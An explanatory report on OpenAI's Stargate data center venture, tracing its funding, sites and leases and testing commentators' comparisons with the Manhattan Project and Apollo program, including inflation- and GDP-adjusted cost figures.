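# The Stargate Project compared with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program

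## What did Stargate pledge, and what has come of it?

The Stargate Project is a private venture to build data centers in the United States for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its founders announced it on January 21, 2025, as a $500 billion project. Commentators soon compared it with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, both of which the federal government ran and paid for.

The Manhattan Project (1942 to 1946) was the American wartime effort, with British and Canadian help, to make an atomic bomb. The Army Corps of Engineers ran it under General Leslie Groves, while the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the weapons. Most of the roughly $2 billion spent (in 1940s dollars) went into plants in Tennessee and Washington State that made enriched uranium and plutonium. The project tested a bomb in July 1945,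 and in August American aircraft dropped one on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki.

NASA, the civilian space agency, ran the Apollo program (fiscal years 1960 to 1973) to land people on the Moon. President John F. Kennedy set the goal in 1961. Congress funded it year by year, at a total of about $26 billion, and private contractors built most of the hardware. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on July 20, 1969, and five more crews landed by the end of 1972.

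### The announcement of January 2025

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), signed jointly with SoftBank, describes a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in AI infrastructure for OpenAI. It adds, "We will begin deploying $100 billion immediately." Neither sentence commits anyone to very much. The first states only an intention, and "deploying" in the second has no fixed meaning in accounting. It could cover money spent, money under contract or money that a partner has set aside.

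SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, took "financial responsibility" for Stargate, and OpenAI took "operational responsibility". SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, became Stargate's chairman. The other two initial shareholders were Oracle, a software and cloud computing company, and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi. The chip companies Nvidia and Arm joined as technology partners, as did Microsoft, until then OpenAI's main supplier of computing. The Financial Times reported the same week that the data centers would serve only OpenAI.

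The partners said the plan would secure American leadership in AI, create "hundreds of thousands of American jobs" and provide "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies". They also called it a critical step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. The White House gave a lower number for jobs, 100,000, but said they would come almost immediately. Nobody published the reasoning behind either number. For scale, OpenAI later forecast that one very large campus in Ohio would create 35,000 construction jobs spread over six years and 2,500 permanent ones.

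President Donald Trump launched the venture at the White House, with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Son alongside. Trump called it the largest AI infrastructure project in history and promised emergency declarations to speed it up, especially in energy supply. The government put in no money. The new administration was one day old, but the Washington Post reported that the companies had been working on the deal for months before Trump won the election. OpenAI and Microsoft had also used the name "Stargate" in 2024 for an earlier $100 billion supercomputer. OpenAI and SoftBank wrote that the buildout was "currently underway, starting in Texas", and Ellison said that ten data centers were being built there, in Abilene.

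### The dispute over the money

Two days after the launch, the technology news site The Information reported how the shareholders planned to split the cost. SoftBank and OpenAI would each invest $19 billion for a 40 percent stake, and Oracle and MGX would each invest $7 billion. The total of $52 billion is about half of the $100 billion promised for immediate use and about a tenth of the full pledge. Other investors and lenders would have to supply the rest.

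Elon Musk, who owns the rival AI company xAI and was then advising Trump, had already said publicly that the partners did not have the money. Altman replied that Musk was wrong. Rene Haas, the chief executive of Arm, called the backing "quite solid", although Arm was a partner in the venture and is mostly owned by SoftBank. Musk had a case in the narrow sense that the partners plainly did not have $500 billion in cash. But large infrastructure projects seldom start with all the cash in hand. Developers usually borrow against the rent a future tenant has agreed to pay, so the better test was whether lenders would finance the project.

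Lenders at first backed one site rather than the whole venture. In April 2025 SoftBank said it expected to borrow its first $10 billion from the Japanese bank Mizuho and other lenders. In May JPMorgan Chase agreed to lend $2.3 billion for the Abilene site. In August Bloomberg reported that the $500 billion project had not started and had raised no funds toward its budget. Bloomberg blamed uncertain markets, American trade policy and doubts about how to value AI hardware.

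Builders had been at work in Abilene, Texas, since before January, but a separate joint venture of the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, the developer Crusoe and Primary Digital Infrastructure was developing the site and leasing it to Oracle. The company announced at the White House was not raising the money, which is why the project could still be unstarted in August. Most of what is now called Stargate has followed the Abilene pattern, in which OpenAI or Oracle signs up as the customer and another company borrows the money and builds.

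### The sites

On September 23, 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more sites: Shackelford County and Milam County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Lordstown in Ohio, and a Midwest location they had yet to identify. They said that these sites and Abilene brought planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts and investment to over $400 billion within three years. (The industry now measures large sites by electrical power, and a gigawatt is one billion watts.) They also said they were on course to secure their full "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment" by the end of 2025. The January announcement contains no figure in gigawatts, so the 10-gigawatt target seems to have been added later. "Secure" here meant choosing sites and signing agreements, not building.

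Abilene is the furthest along. Oracle said on November 20, 2026 that the campus was nearly complete and that OpenAI had trained its Astra-6 model there. According to Oninvest's *Oracle shares fall on reports of a threat*, Blue Owl largely owns the $15 billion facility, with about $3 billion of its own money and $10 billion raised from JPMorgan. Oracle's rent under a 15-year lease is meant to pay that back. Oninvest also gave a launch date of mid-2027, presumably for the finished campus, since part of it is already in use.

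The next site is in Shackelford County, where Vantage Data Centers is building a campus named Stargate Frontier. Power was the obstacle, because the first permit for a gas plant on the site allowed 709 megawatts, less than half of what the campus needs, and Texas had stopped approving such plants for two months. Thomas (2026) reported in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* that the state issued a new permit on November 19, 2026, for 620 gas engines with a combined 2,582 megawatts, and that construction was well under way. The next day, Oracle said it expected to receive racks of Nvidia's newest chips there within weeks. Some political risk remains because the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, promised during the campaign to pause data center permits.

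New Mexico has gone worst. The campus there, Project Jupiter, is to have 2.45 gigawatts, and a subsidiary of Blue Owl is building it with Oracle as the main tenant. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists the chips as Oracle's property, for OpenAI's use, and projects computing capacity equal to about 5.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2028. Whether the electricity will be there in time is another matter:

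- In May 2026 Oracle dropped its plan for a large gas-fired power plant, after the developers failed to get land use permits, and turned to gas-powered fuel cells. Wilkins (2026), in *Trump's Stargate AI Project in Huge Trouble*, noted that nobody has used fuel cells on anything like this scale.
- The fuel cells need gas too. The pipeline slipped to February 2027 after the state twice refused its route, as Stan (2026), in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*, reported in August.
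- On September 24 Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party from its obligations when events outside its control prevent it from meeting them.
- In mid-October crews were at work on the data center, but the developers had not started on the power plant, because they were still waiting for an air quality permit. Gentin (2026), in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*, described the site. By the end of that month, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026), neither the state's environment department nor the hearing officer would rule on whether the timetable was workable.

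Wilkins took the notice as a sign that the project was close to collapse. Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, read it as a way for Oracle to put off payments if the site misses its 2028 opening. Wheatley's reading fits the facts better, since Oracle said that the project was on schedule and that it was fully committed, and Blue Owl said that the notice left the financial commitments unchanged. Still, Oracle would have had little reason to send the notice if it had been sure of the schedule.

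In December 2025, Bloomberg had already reported that Oracle had delayed some of its OpenAI data centers from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labor and materials. Fortune (2025) quoted Jonathan Koomey, a data center researcher, who guessed that the New Mexico site was among them. The same month, Blue Owl declined to finance a $10 billion, 1-gigawatt site for OpenAI in Saline Township, Michigan. Business Recorder's *Oracle data center plan hit as Blue Owl walks* (2025) attributed this to stalled negotiations amid concern about Oracle's debt. Oracle said its developer had chosen a better partner.

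### The Ohio lease

The largest commitment so far, which does not carry the Stargate name, is a 20-year lease in Pike County, Ohio, that OpenAI (2026) announced on August 17, 2026. The site is on the grounds of a former uranium enrichment plant. The lease covers about 8 gigawatts of computing equipment; the 10 gigawatts reported in headlines is roughly the new generating capacity planned for the site. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the campus. OpenAI will pay rent from its revenue and money from investors, and only on capacity that is finished and available.

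Nvidia is buying $1.5 billion of SB Energy's shares and has given a guarantee on the first 4.25 gigawatts that could cost it up to $105 billion. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* explains that Nvidia would owe money under the guarantee only if OpenAI stopped paying its rent or became insolvent. The owners would then look for another tenant or sell the assets, and Nvidia would make up the difference between what they recovered and an agreed minimum. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays out.

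OpenAI has not published the cost of the campus. The New York Times reported that it could reach $500 billion, according to Nelson in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County*. Two weeks before the deal, Udinmwen (2026) suggested an even higher total in *OpenAI's giant Ohio AI project could exceed $500 billion in investments*. The supporting works include $33 billion for gas-fired power and $4.2 billion for transmission lines, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*.

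One campus could therefore cost as much as the entire pledge of January 2025, though on a slower schedule. The first 800 megawatts should open in 2028 and construction should run to 2032, whereas Stargate's four years end in January 2029. The gas plant now seeking permits would provide about 2 of the 9.2 gigawatts planned. OpenAI made the project conditional on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

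The federal government is more involved here than it was at the launch, though it still isn't paying for the data center. The Department of Energy controls part of the land, and federal agencies are handling the permits under a program that coordinates their reviews and publishes deadlines.

### Pledged, contracted and spent

Reported costs per unit of planned capacity differ so widely across these sites that the figures cannot all be measuring the same thing. The table includes a site in Georgia, apparently outside Stargate, that OpenAI announced in July 2026 (Collins 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*).

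| Site or group of sites | Capacity (gigawatts) | Reported cost | Cost per gigawatt | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sites named by September 2025 | nearly 7 | over $400 billion | about $57 billion | the partners |
| Ohio | about 8 | up to $500 billion | about $63 billion | Nelson |
| New Mexico, whole campus | 2.45 | $165 billion | about $67 billion | Stan |
| New Mexico, data center | 2.45 | $18 billion | about $7 billion | Wilkins |
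| Michigan | 1 | $10 billion | $10 billion | Business Recorder |
| Georgia | 3.2 | $30 billion | about $9 billion | Collins |

Most likely, the lower figures cover land, buildings and some of the power supply, and the higher ones also include the chips. The Wall Street Journal's report that Ohio will hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips supports this. If so, most of the $500 billion would buy computing equipment, and a $10 billion figure for a site is not directly comparable with the pledge because it leaves out the chips.

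The sum the partners have contracted is different again. In the main agreement, OpenAI committed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, according to press reports repeated in *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* (Faisal, 2026). These payments for computing can't be added to the construction costs, because they ultimately cover them. At Abilene, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, Oracle pays rent to the owners of the buildings, and the owners repay JPMorgan, so the same dollar can be counted in OpenAI's contract, Oracle's lease and the bank's loan.

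Oracle carries much of the risk in between. Its lease commitments, for all customers, rose from $100 billion to $248 billion in late 2025, according to w.media's *Oracle scrambles to calm nerves after stocks fall*. In November 2026 it raised another $20 billion, half in shares and half in debt, then said it had all the funding it needed for the OpenAI contract. It added that any media reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong", but did not say which reports it meant, as Dina (2026) pointed out in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*. Oracle's statement was about its own ability to build and did not address whether OpenAI can pay for what it builds.

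None of the partners appears to have published a running total of the money spent. The clearest sum tied to a single working site is the $13 billion that Blue Owl put up or borrowed for Abilene, which seems to exclude the chips. Oracle's accounts give a rough upper bound on its own share. It spent $28.5 billion on all capital projects in the quarter that ended in August 2026, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier. Over a full year, that rate would come to $114 billion, close to the $125 billion a year that the pledge implies, but Oracle also builds for other customers and the figure does not separate out OpenAI's part.

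## Who made the comparison, and what did they mean by it?

The comparison began on the day of the launch, January 21, 2025, with the BGR headline *New $500 Billion Stargate Initiative Is Basically The Manhattan Project For AI*. The article did not return to the comparison. It listed the partners and the buildings, and quoted praise from Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box. In uses like this one, "Manhattan Project" meant little more than "very large". Other people used the comparison to make specific points, which often conflict.

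### Size

*Stargate AI-1*, by the blogger thezvi, collects many of the first reactions to Stargate, including a joke by the policy analyst Samuel Hammond. Hammond wrote that "we" were going to spend more than ten times the budget of the Manhattan Project on "digital brains that can do anything human brains can do but better" and also create over 100,000 good American jobs. He was mocking the talk of jobs, since machines that do all mental work better than people would presumably put many people out of work. He mentioned the Manhattan Project only to show the size of the budget.

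A newsletter reposted in XAGI Labs' *Project Stargate* put the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project at $35 billion, about a fourteenth of Stargate's $500 billion, but still called the two comparable in scale. That can only be true relative to the size of the economy. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, made the comparison on that basis, writing on X that Stargate matched both Apollo and the Manhattan Project as a fraction of GDP. Brown argued that investment on that scale happens only when people have carefully vetted the science and believe it will succeed.

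This inference is weak because Stargate's founders had not yet spent the money, and companies have put very large sums into projects that failed. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI’s Stargate may be tech’s biggest gamble ever*, gives the example of Meta's $50 billion venture into virtual worlds.

Goldman, then a reporter at Fortune, used the Manhattan Project to reach the opposite conclusion from Brown's, that Stargate was the bigger gamble. Goldman argued that the government paid for the atomic bomb and the science was well understood, whereas private investors were backing Stargate without knowing what it would produce or how it would make money. Goldman is right about who paid but makes the bomb project sound less risky than it was. Physicists understood fission by 1942, but nobody had made plutonium in quantity or knew which method of enriching uranium would work best, so the Army paid for several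 at once.

OpenAI's executives have compared their buildout to Apollo. In *I met Sam Altman in Texas*, Goldman (2025) describes suggesting the Hoover Dam to Altman as a comparison during a visit to Abilene that September. Altman thought the "vibe was right" but preferred airplane factories, container ships and the industries that grew up around them, and then added Apollo. That autumn Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told CNBC that the buildout made Apollo "almost small in comparison", as Goldman (2025) reported in *Meet the power broker of the AI age*. OpenAI had by then committed about $1.4 trillion to some 30 gigawatts of computing, so Brockman was describing more than the January pledge. He also said he expected economic returns. Both men were promoting an investment. Apollo suits that purpose because few people fear it, but it did not earn the kind of return that aircraft and container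 shipping did, where heavy spending created whole industries.

### A race with China

*Project Stargate*, in the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, drew the fullest parallel with the 1940s. It starts on October 9, 1941, when President Franklin Roosevelt gave initial approval to research on a bomb that nobody was sure could work. It then moves to Trump presenting Stargate in the Roosevelt Room of the White House. It compares Altman to Oppenheimer and China to Nazi Germany. Calcalist argued that the world would not want China to lead in AI, just as it would not have wanted Germany to win the race for the bomb.

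The comparison is weakest on the president's role. Roosevelt approved a federal project, whereas Trump, as Calcalist acknowledged, was taking credit for a private investment. Calcalist described the government's contribution as deregulation.

According to ZNetwork's *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, Germany had already abandoned its effort to build a bomb by the time the Manhattan Project gathered momentum. The Americans did not know this and believed they were still in a race. China, by contrast, was clearly competing in January 2025. The day before Stargate's launch, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled OpenAI's o1, and made it free for anyone to download.

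David Shapiro, an AI commentator and former engineer, likened Stargate to both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Kowatek's *OpenAI Stargate is a $500B bet*, a repost of a VentureBeat article of January 22, 2025, quotes him as saying that America had "just won geopolitics for the next 50 years". He argued that when America decides something matters and backs it with this kind of money, it happens. But people remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they succeeded, so the two aren't evidence of how often large projects succeed.

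Fifty years was also far too long. The Manhattan Project gave the United States a four-year lead, which ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI whom Goldman quoted, expected China to have superintelligent AI no more than a year after the United States, unless there was a war. The entrepreneur Arnaud Bertrand questioned whether the money was buying any advantage. Bertrand claimed that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's models at 3 percent of the cost, and that OpenAI might therefore be "fighting the last war".

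### Danger

On January 23, 2025, the Telegraph ran a column by Sam Ashworth-Hayes under the headline "America's $500bn Manhattan project is an effort to make humanity obsolete". The headline includes the sum, but the comparison is mainly about what the project might do to people. The fear is that people will no longer be needed, which is a different kind of harm from being killed by a bomb. Like Hammond's joke about jobs, the column takes the partners at their word that they are trying to build AGI.

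Spencer Schiff, another commentator in thezvi's collection, complained that after the "AGI Manhattan Project announcement", reporters asked questions for half an hour and only one of them asked about it. Thezvi agreed that this was strange, but did not think Stargate deserved the name.

ZNetwork drew its warning from the atomic scientists. The first technical study to find the bomb feasible also cautioned that using it would probably kill many civilians, which might make it unsuitable as a weapon. Some of the scientists later objected to the military use of their work, but wartime secrecy kept their objections from having much effect. This is a good argument against a secret military program, but it applies less well to Stargate, whose critics have had no trouble being heard.

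### One effort among several

Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, made the best early objection to the comparison. Belfield called Stargate a remarkable step but pointed out that Microsoft alone would spend $80 billion on data centers that year, over half of it in the United States. Stargate's $100 billion was more, but "a comparable figure". A commentator named Rob S. replied that this was misleading because Microsoft's spending was itself enormous and highly unusual. Belfield agreed at once, and compared the moment to the building of the railways, the interstate highways and the telephone network. Belfield's objection was to the idea that Stargate was the only effort, "the manhattan/Apollo project".

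Rob S. was right that one abnormal sum doesn't make another one normal. But Belfield was making a different point, about uniqueness, which the reply doesn't refute. In 1943 the United States had one project to build an atomic bomb, and in 1965 it had one program to land people on the Moon. In 2025 it had several competing companies building data centers for AI.

If anything, Belfield was generous to Stargate, because its partners had not promised to spend the $100 billion within the year. Microsoft already had the money it was spending. When CNBC asked its chief executive, Satya Nadella, whether Stargate had the funds, he said only that he was "good for my $80 billion". Later figures also support Belfield's point. According to an economic analysis that Goldman cited in September 2025, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would spend $364 billion on AI-driven capital projects in that fiscal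 year, almost three times the $125 billion a year that Stargate's pledge implies.

thezvi sided mostly with Belfield. The money would go to many separate sites, and forecasters had already expected investment on this scale. At $80 billion a year, Microsoft would spend $400 billion in five years, and probably more than $500 billion as its budget grew. The blogger did allow one difference. Microsoft builds for all its customers, whereas Stargate's whole $500 billion was for OpenAI, a company that investors had recently valued at about $170 billion.

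### Calls for a government project

Before Stargate existed, "Manhattan Project for AI" usually meant a government-run project. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that AI would become essential to military competition, so the national security state would take over AI research and the major data centers and lock down their secrets. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* summarizes this argument and finds its premises believable, but disputes that they make a takeover inevitable.

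On November 19, 2024, two months before Stargate launched, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made 32 recommendations in its annual report. The first, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress should establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, with a role for the Pentagon. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that leading AI companies would receive long-term government contracts and funding under the plan. The companies would do the work, toward a goal that Congress chose and paid for. The commission gave no specific investment strategy.

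Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, replied that the commission had picked the wrong precedent. Matt Chessen works at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They put the cost of both programs at roughly 0.4 percent of GDP a year, so their objection was not about size. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at a single weapon, while Apollo was public and civilian, and its technology had many uses. They argued that AGI will also have many uses, so the country that applies it best across its economy will gain more than one that only invents it.

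They argue that a secret AGI program would arouse the same public suspicion as nuclear power. In their view, nuclear power lost the public's trust largely through its association with weapons, although by their count it had caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years. They say secrecy would also concentrate power in a few hands and encourage a race to build power plants and data centers. China is strong in that kind of building and planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035. They also argue that knowledge of how to build AI had already spread too far to be kept secret.

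Chessen and Martell's alternative would teach people and small businesses to use AI, fund research that companies neglect, and pay for work on safety and security. It would also build shared stores of data, expand the energy supply, and use diplomacy to keep the rivalry with China from escalating. These aims are reasonable but not much like Apollo, which had one goal, a deadline and an agency in charge. Kennedy also chose the Moon to beat the Soviet Union. Chessen and Martell draw on Apollo's reputation more than its method. Stargate could help with the energy supply, but a data center developer has little commercial reason to pay for most of the rest.

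In November 2025 the Trump administration took up the commission's language for a different purpose. It issued an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Department of Energy to speed up scientific research with AI. In the order, the White House (2025) called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It also traced the department and its national laboratories back to the wartime project, which partly explains the choice of precedent.

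The Genesis Mission order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, not cost. Officials were less careful. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, reported that they compared the mission's scale to both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* used Apollo in its headline and quoted the order's comparison to the Manhattan Project. By this time the two names had become nearly interchangeable. Genesis is a government program, as the commission wanted, but its stated aim is scientific discovery, not AGI.

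### A "private Manhattan Project"

Calling Stargate a private Manhattan Project credits a large private investment with the authority of a government program. Shapiro's rule, for example, begins "When America decides something matters", but in January 2025 the decision came from a group of private investors, and the one responsible for the money was Japanese. Calcalist similarly suggested government authority when it wrote that Trump saw the need for a "government-supported initiative", though the same article noted the absence of government spending.

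Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* uses a stricter definition: the US government must initiate the project, the project must consolidate the computing resources of private companies, and investment must reach a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. Stargate fails at least the first two conditions, because private companies initiated it and Microsoft, Google and others kept their own data centers.

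Epoch AI estimated that a project meeting its definition could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027, around 500 times as many as the largest model to date had needed. Stargate's nickname is no reason to expect the same of it, because the estimate assumes the pooled resources of an industry and Stargate is one company. The nickname also gives a false impression of oversight, since Congress can question and cut a federal program but has no budget line for Stargate. The former congressman Justin Amash was alarmed by the mixture of government and business, a "U.S. government-announced partnership of megacorporations" that claimed both national security and the benefit of humanity as its purpose.

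Some people expected the private project to become a public one. A reader of thezvi's post predicted that within four years Stargate and other private computing would become "an actual Manhattan Project". The reader cited the hydrogen bomb, which went from speculation to American policy within months of the first Soviet nuclear test, and suggested that DeepSeek's R1 might give a similar shock. Almost two years later, the data centers are still privately owned.

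The nickname was still in use after the launch. In February 2026, TokenRing's *The $500 Billion Blueprint* stated that people in Washington frequently call Stargate the "Manhattan Project for AI". This is promotional writing and poor evidence of how officials talk. A few months earlier, the White House had issued an order comparing Genesis, rather than Stargate, to the Manhattan Project.

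## How does the cost compare?

Before adjusting for inflation, Stargate's $500 billion is about 265 times what the United States spent on the Manhattan Project and 19 times what it spent on Apollo. After adjusting for inflation, it is about 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project and twice the cost of Apollo. Relative to the size of the economy, Stargate is about twice as large as the Manhattan Project and half as large as Apollo.

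### What the totals include

Brookings, a research institute in Washington, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $1.89 billion from 1942 to the end of 1945. The figure covers building and running the plants and laboratories, raw materials, research and overhead. It excludes the $76 million (in 1996 dollars) that the Army Air Forces spent on adapting bombers and training their crews.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives a higher total for the Manhattan Project, $2.2 billion. That total includes spending into 1946, when a civilian commission took over the work. The report was written for members of Congress who wanted a model for energy research.

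The same report puts Apollo at $19.4 billion, below the $25.8 billion that most recent writers use. *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (Dreier, 2019) explains the difference. Casey Dreier, who works for The Planetary Society, a group that promotes space exploration, rebuilt the cost from the budgets NASA sent to Congress each year. Spacecraft, rockets, development and mission operations came to $20.6 billion, and ground facilities, salaries and the tracking network added $5.2 billion. The total is within 2 percent of the $25.4 billion that NASA reported to Congress in 1973.

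The lower figure comes from a NASA reference work that omits all indirect costs. It also leaves out spending on the Saturn I rocket before fiscal year 1964, although the rocket first flew in 1961. Dreier's total is clearly the better one, though he says he counted generously, including anything likely to have contributed to the lunar effort. Adding the Gemini flights and the robotic probes that prepared for Apollo would bring his total to $28 billion.

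The Manhattan and Apollo totals are final, whereas Stargate's $500 billion is an opening estimate. The early estimates for the bomb were far too low. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) reports that Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, told Roosevelt at the end of 1942 that the bomb would cost $400 million, about a fifth of the final bill. The Congressional Research Service cites an even earlier estimate of $148 million. Stargate could also cost more than estimated, or its backers could spend less than they pledged. The older totals also include years of running costs, which the pledge seems to leave out.

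### In today's dollars

The usual present-day figure for the Manhattan Project is $36 billion. Tunguz's *Just how much are we spending on AI?* uses this figure and adjusts for inflation with the consumer price index (CPI), which tracks what households pay. The $36 billion comes from rounding the original cost to $2 billion and multiplying by about 18. On this basis, Stargate is 14 times as large.

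Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, objects to using the CPI because "atomic bombs are not really consumer goods". In 2011 he gave a range of $20 billion to $40 billion. He preferred the high end because he thought the GDP deflator, an index of prices across the whole economy, was better suited to a large construction project. But that index gives a figure near the low end. The Congressional Research Service used a similar index and got $22 billion in 2008 dollars, even though it started from the higher total.

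*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) switches to an index of production workers' pay, which gives $30 billion in 2012 dollars. That is a sensible choice for a project that was mostly construction. The choice of index has little effect on the comparison, since Stargate would be roughly nine times as large even if the Manhattan Project had cost $40 billion in 2011 dollars.

The choice of inflation adjustment matters more for Apollo. BGR's *How Much Did NASA's Apollo Program Actually Cost The US?* uses the CPI to give a cost of $189 billion in 2025 dollars, which would make Stargate 2.6 times as large. That figure is too low, because it would be right only if NASA had spent all the money in 1973, the program's last year, when prices were much higher than in the mid-1960s. Spending peaked in 1966, when consumer prices were about a tenth of what they are now. Adjusting each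 year's spending separately gives roughly $250 billion, so Stargate is about twice as large. Another sign of the problem is that adding $2.2 billion for Gemini and the probes raises BGR's adjusted total by $91 billion.

Dreier prefers the NASA New Start Index, which tracks the costs of aerospace projects. His spreadsheet puts Apollo's cost at $298 billion in 2024 dollars, and The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* updates this to $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Stargate is 1.7 times the first figure and 1.6 times the second.

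The NASA index is the right one for estimating what it would cost to repeat Apollo. It is less clearly suited to a comparison with data centers, because the price of computing has moved very differently from the price of rockets. The CPI has one advantage for that comparison, which is that it measures both sums by what households could have bought with the money.

### As a share of the economy

A billion dollars was a much larger part of the American economy in 1945 than it is now, even after adjusting for inflation. Dividing a project's cost by GDP at the time and multiplying by GDP today allows for this. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* gives $30.76 trillion for 2025, compared with $228 billion for 1945. The Manhattan Project's $1.89 billion was 0.83 percent of GDP in 1945, and the same share in 2025 would be about $255 billion. Using the higher cost of $2.2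 billion gives $297 billion. Stargate's cost therefore falls from 14 times the Manhattan Project's to between 1.7 and 2 times.

This method slightly understates the Manhattan Project's cost relative to GDP, because the economy was smaller earlier in the war. It also slightly overstates Stargate's, because the partners would spend the $500 billion over several years in which GDP will probably keep growing.

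Scaled to the 2025 economy, Apollo cost about $940 billion, so Stargate is about half as large. The Apollo figure is based on a third column in Dreier's spreadsheet in *Project Apollo 1960*, which scales the spending year by year and totals $655 billion. According to a note in the spreadsheet, that column is scaled to the economy of 2020, when GDP was $21.4 trillion. Without the adjustment to 2025, Stargate would be about 0.8 times as large as Apollo.

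Apollo's cost is much higher on this measure than on the others because the economy has grown much faster than prices since the 1960s. Repeating Apollo today would therefore take a smaller share of the economy than it did then.

### One year's spending

Total costs also don't show how quickly the money is spent. At $125 billion a year, Stargate would take 0.41 percent of 2025 GDP. The Congressional Research Service puts both the Manhattan Project and Apollo at 0.4 percent of GDP in their most expensive years. Noam Brown probably had this similarity in mind.

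The match is less exact than it looks, because it compares Stargate's planned average with the other two projects' actual peaks. The Manhattan Project averaged about 0.2 percent of GDP a year over its five fiscal years, and Apollo averaged about the same over fourteen. Stargate would average twice as much as either if the partners spend the money on schedule, and its most expensive year could be well above 0.41 percent. However, slow years at the start and end lower Apollo's average, and a four-year plan has less room for those.

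Stargate's planned pace is also fast in dollars. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts Apollo's peak spending at roughly $42 billion a year after inflation. That is a third of Stargate's planned yearly average.

Sources disagree about when Manhattan Project spending peaked. The Congressional Research Service dates the peak to 1946, after the bombs had been dropped, while Brookings gives the more plausible date of 1944. The Congressional Research Service report puts peak spending at both 0.4 percent of GDP and 1 percent of federal spending. Those figures are consistent only if the government was spending about $90 billion a year, as it was in fiscal years 1944 and 1945. By 1946 federal spending had dropped to about $55 billion. The percentages can still be right even if the report's date is wrong.

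Other published percentages differ because they measure different things. Epoch AI uses the same 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project, equivalent to about $122 billion in today's economy, but its figure for the Apollo years, 0.8 percent or $244 billion, covers all of NASA. Apollo accounted for only about half of NASA's spending between 1960 and 1973. The Congressional Research Service reports that Apollo received $3 billion in 1966. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for United States* puts GDP that year at $813 billion, so Apollo's share was just under 0.4 percent.

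Tunguz's table lists peak single-year spending as 0.9 percent of GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.7 percent for Apollo. For the Manhattan Project, however, he used the cost of the entire project, about $2 billion at the time or $36 billion adjusted for inflation, and compared it with the GDP of 1945 alone. The true peak was less than half of that. His Apollo figure is also wrong, since its $59 billion matches NASA's entire 1966 budget. Together, the two errors make the Manhattan Project look larger than Apollo as a share of GDP, when their peak shares were about equal.

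### The burden on the payer

A project's share of GDP shows how large its cost was relative to the economy, but not relative to the payer's budget. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project took 1 percent of federal spending and Apollo took 2.2 percent, although their shares of GDP were the same. The shares of federal spending differed because the government spent about 40 percent of GDP during the war and less than 20 percent in the 1960s.

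If the government were paying for Stargate, $125 billion a year would be a little under 2 percent of its current spending of about $7 trillion, a share between those of the two older projects. The burden is much heavier for the private companies that have to pay. In January 2026, Michael Cembalest, an investment strategist at J.P. Morgan, noted in *Smothering Heights* that OpenAI did not yet earn the $60 billion a year that its Oracle contract requires. Stargate's yearly cost was thus more than twice OpenAI's revenue. It was also about twice the 2025 revenue of the entire AI industry, which the analyst Azeem Azhar estimated at $60 billion, according to Thompson's *Why AI Is Not a Bubble* (2025).

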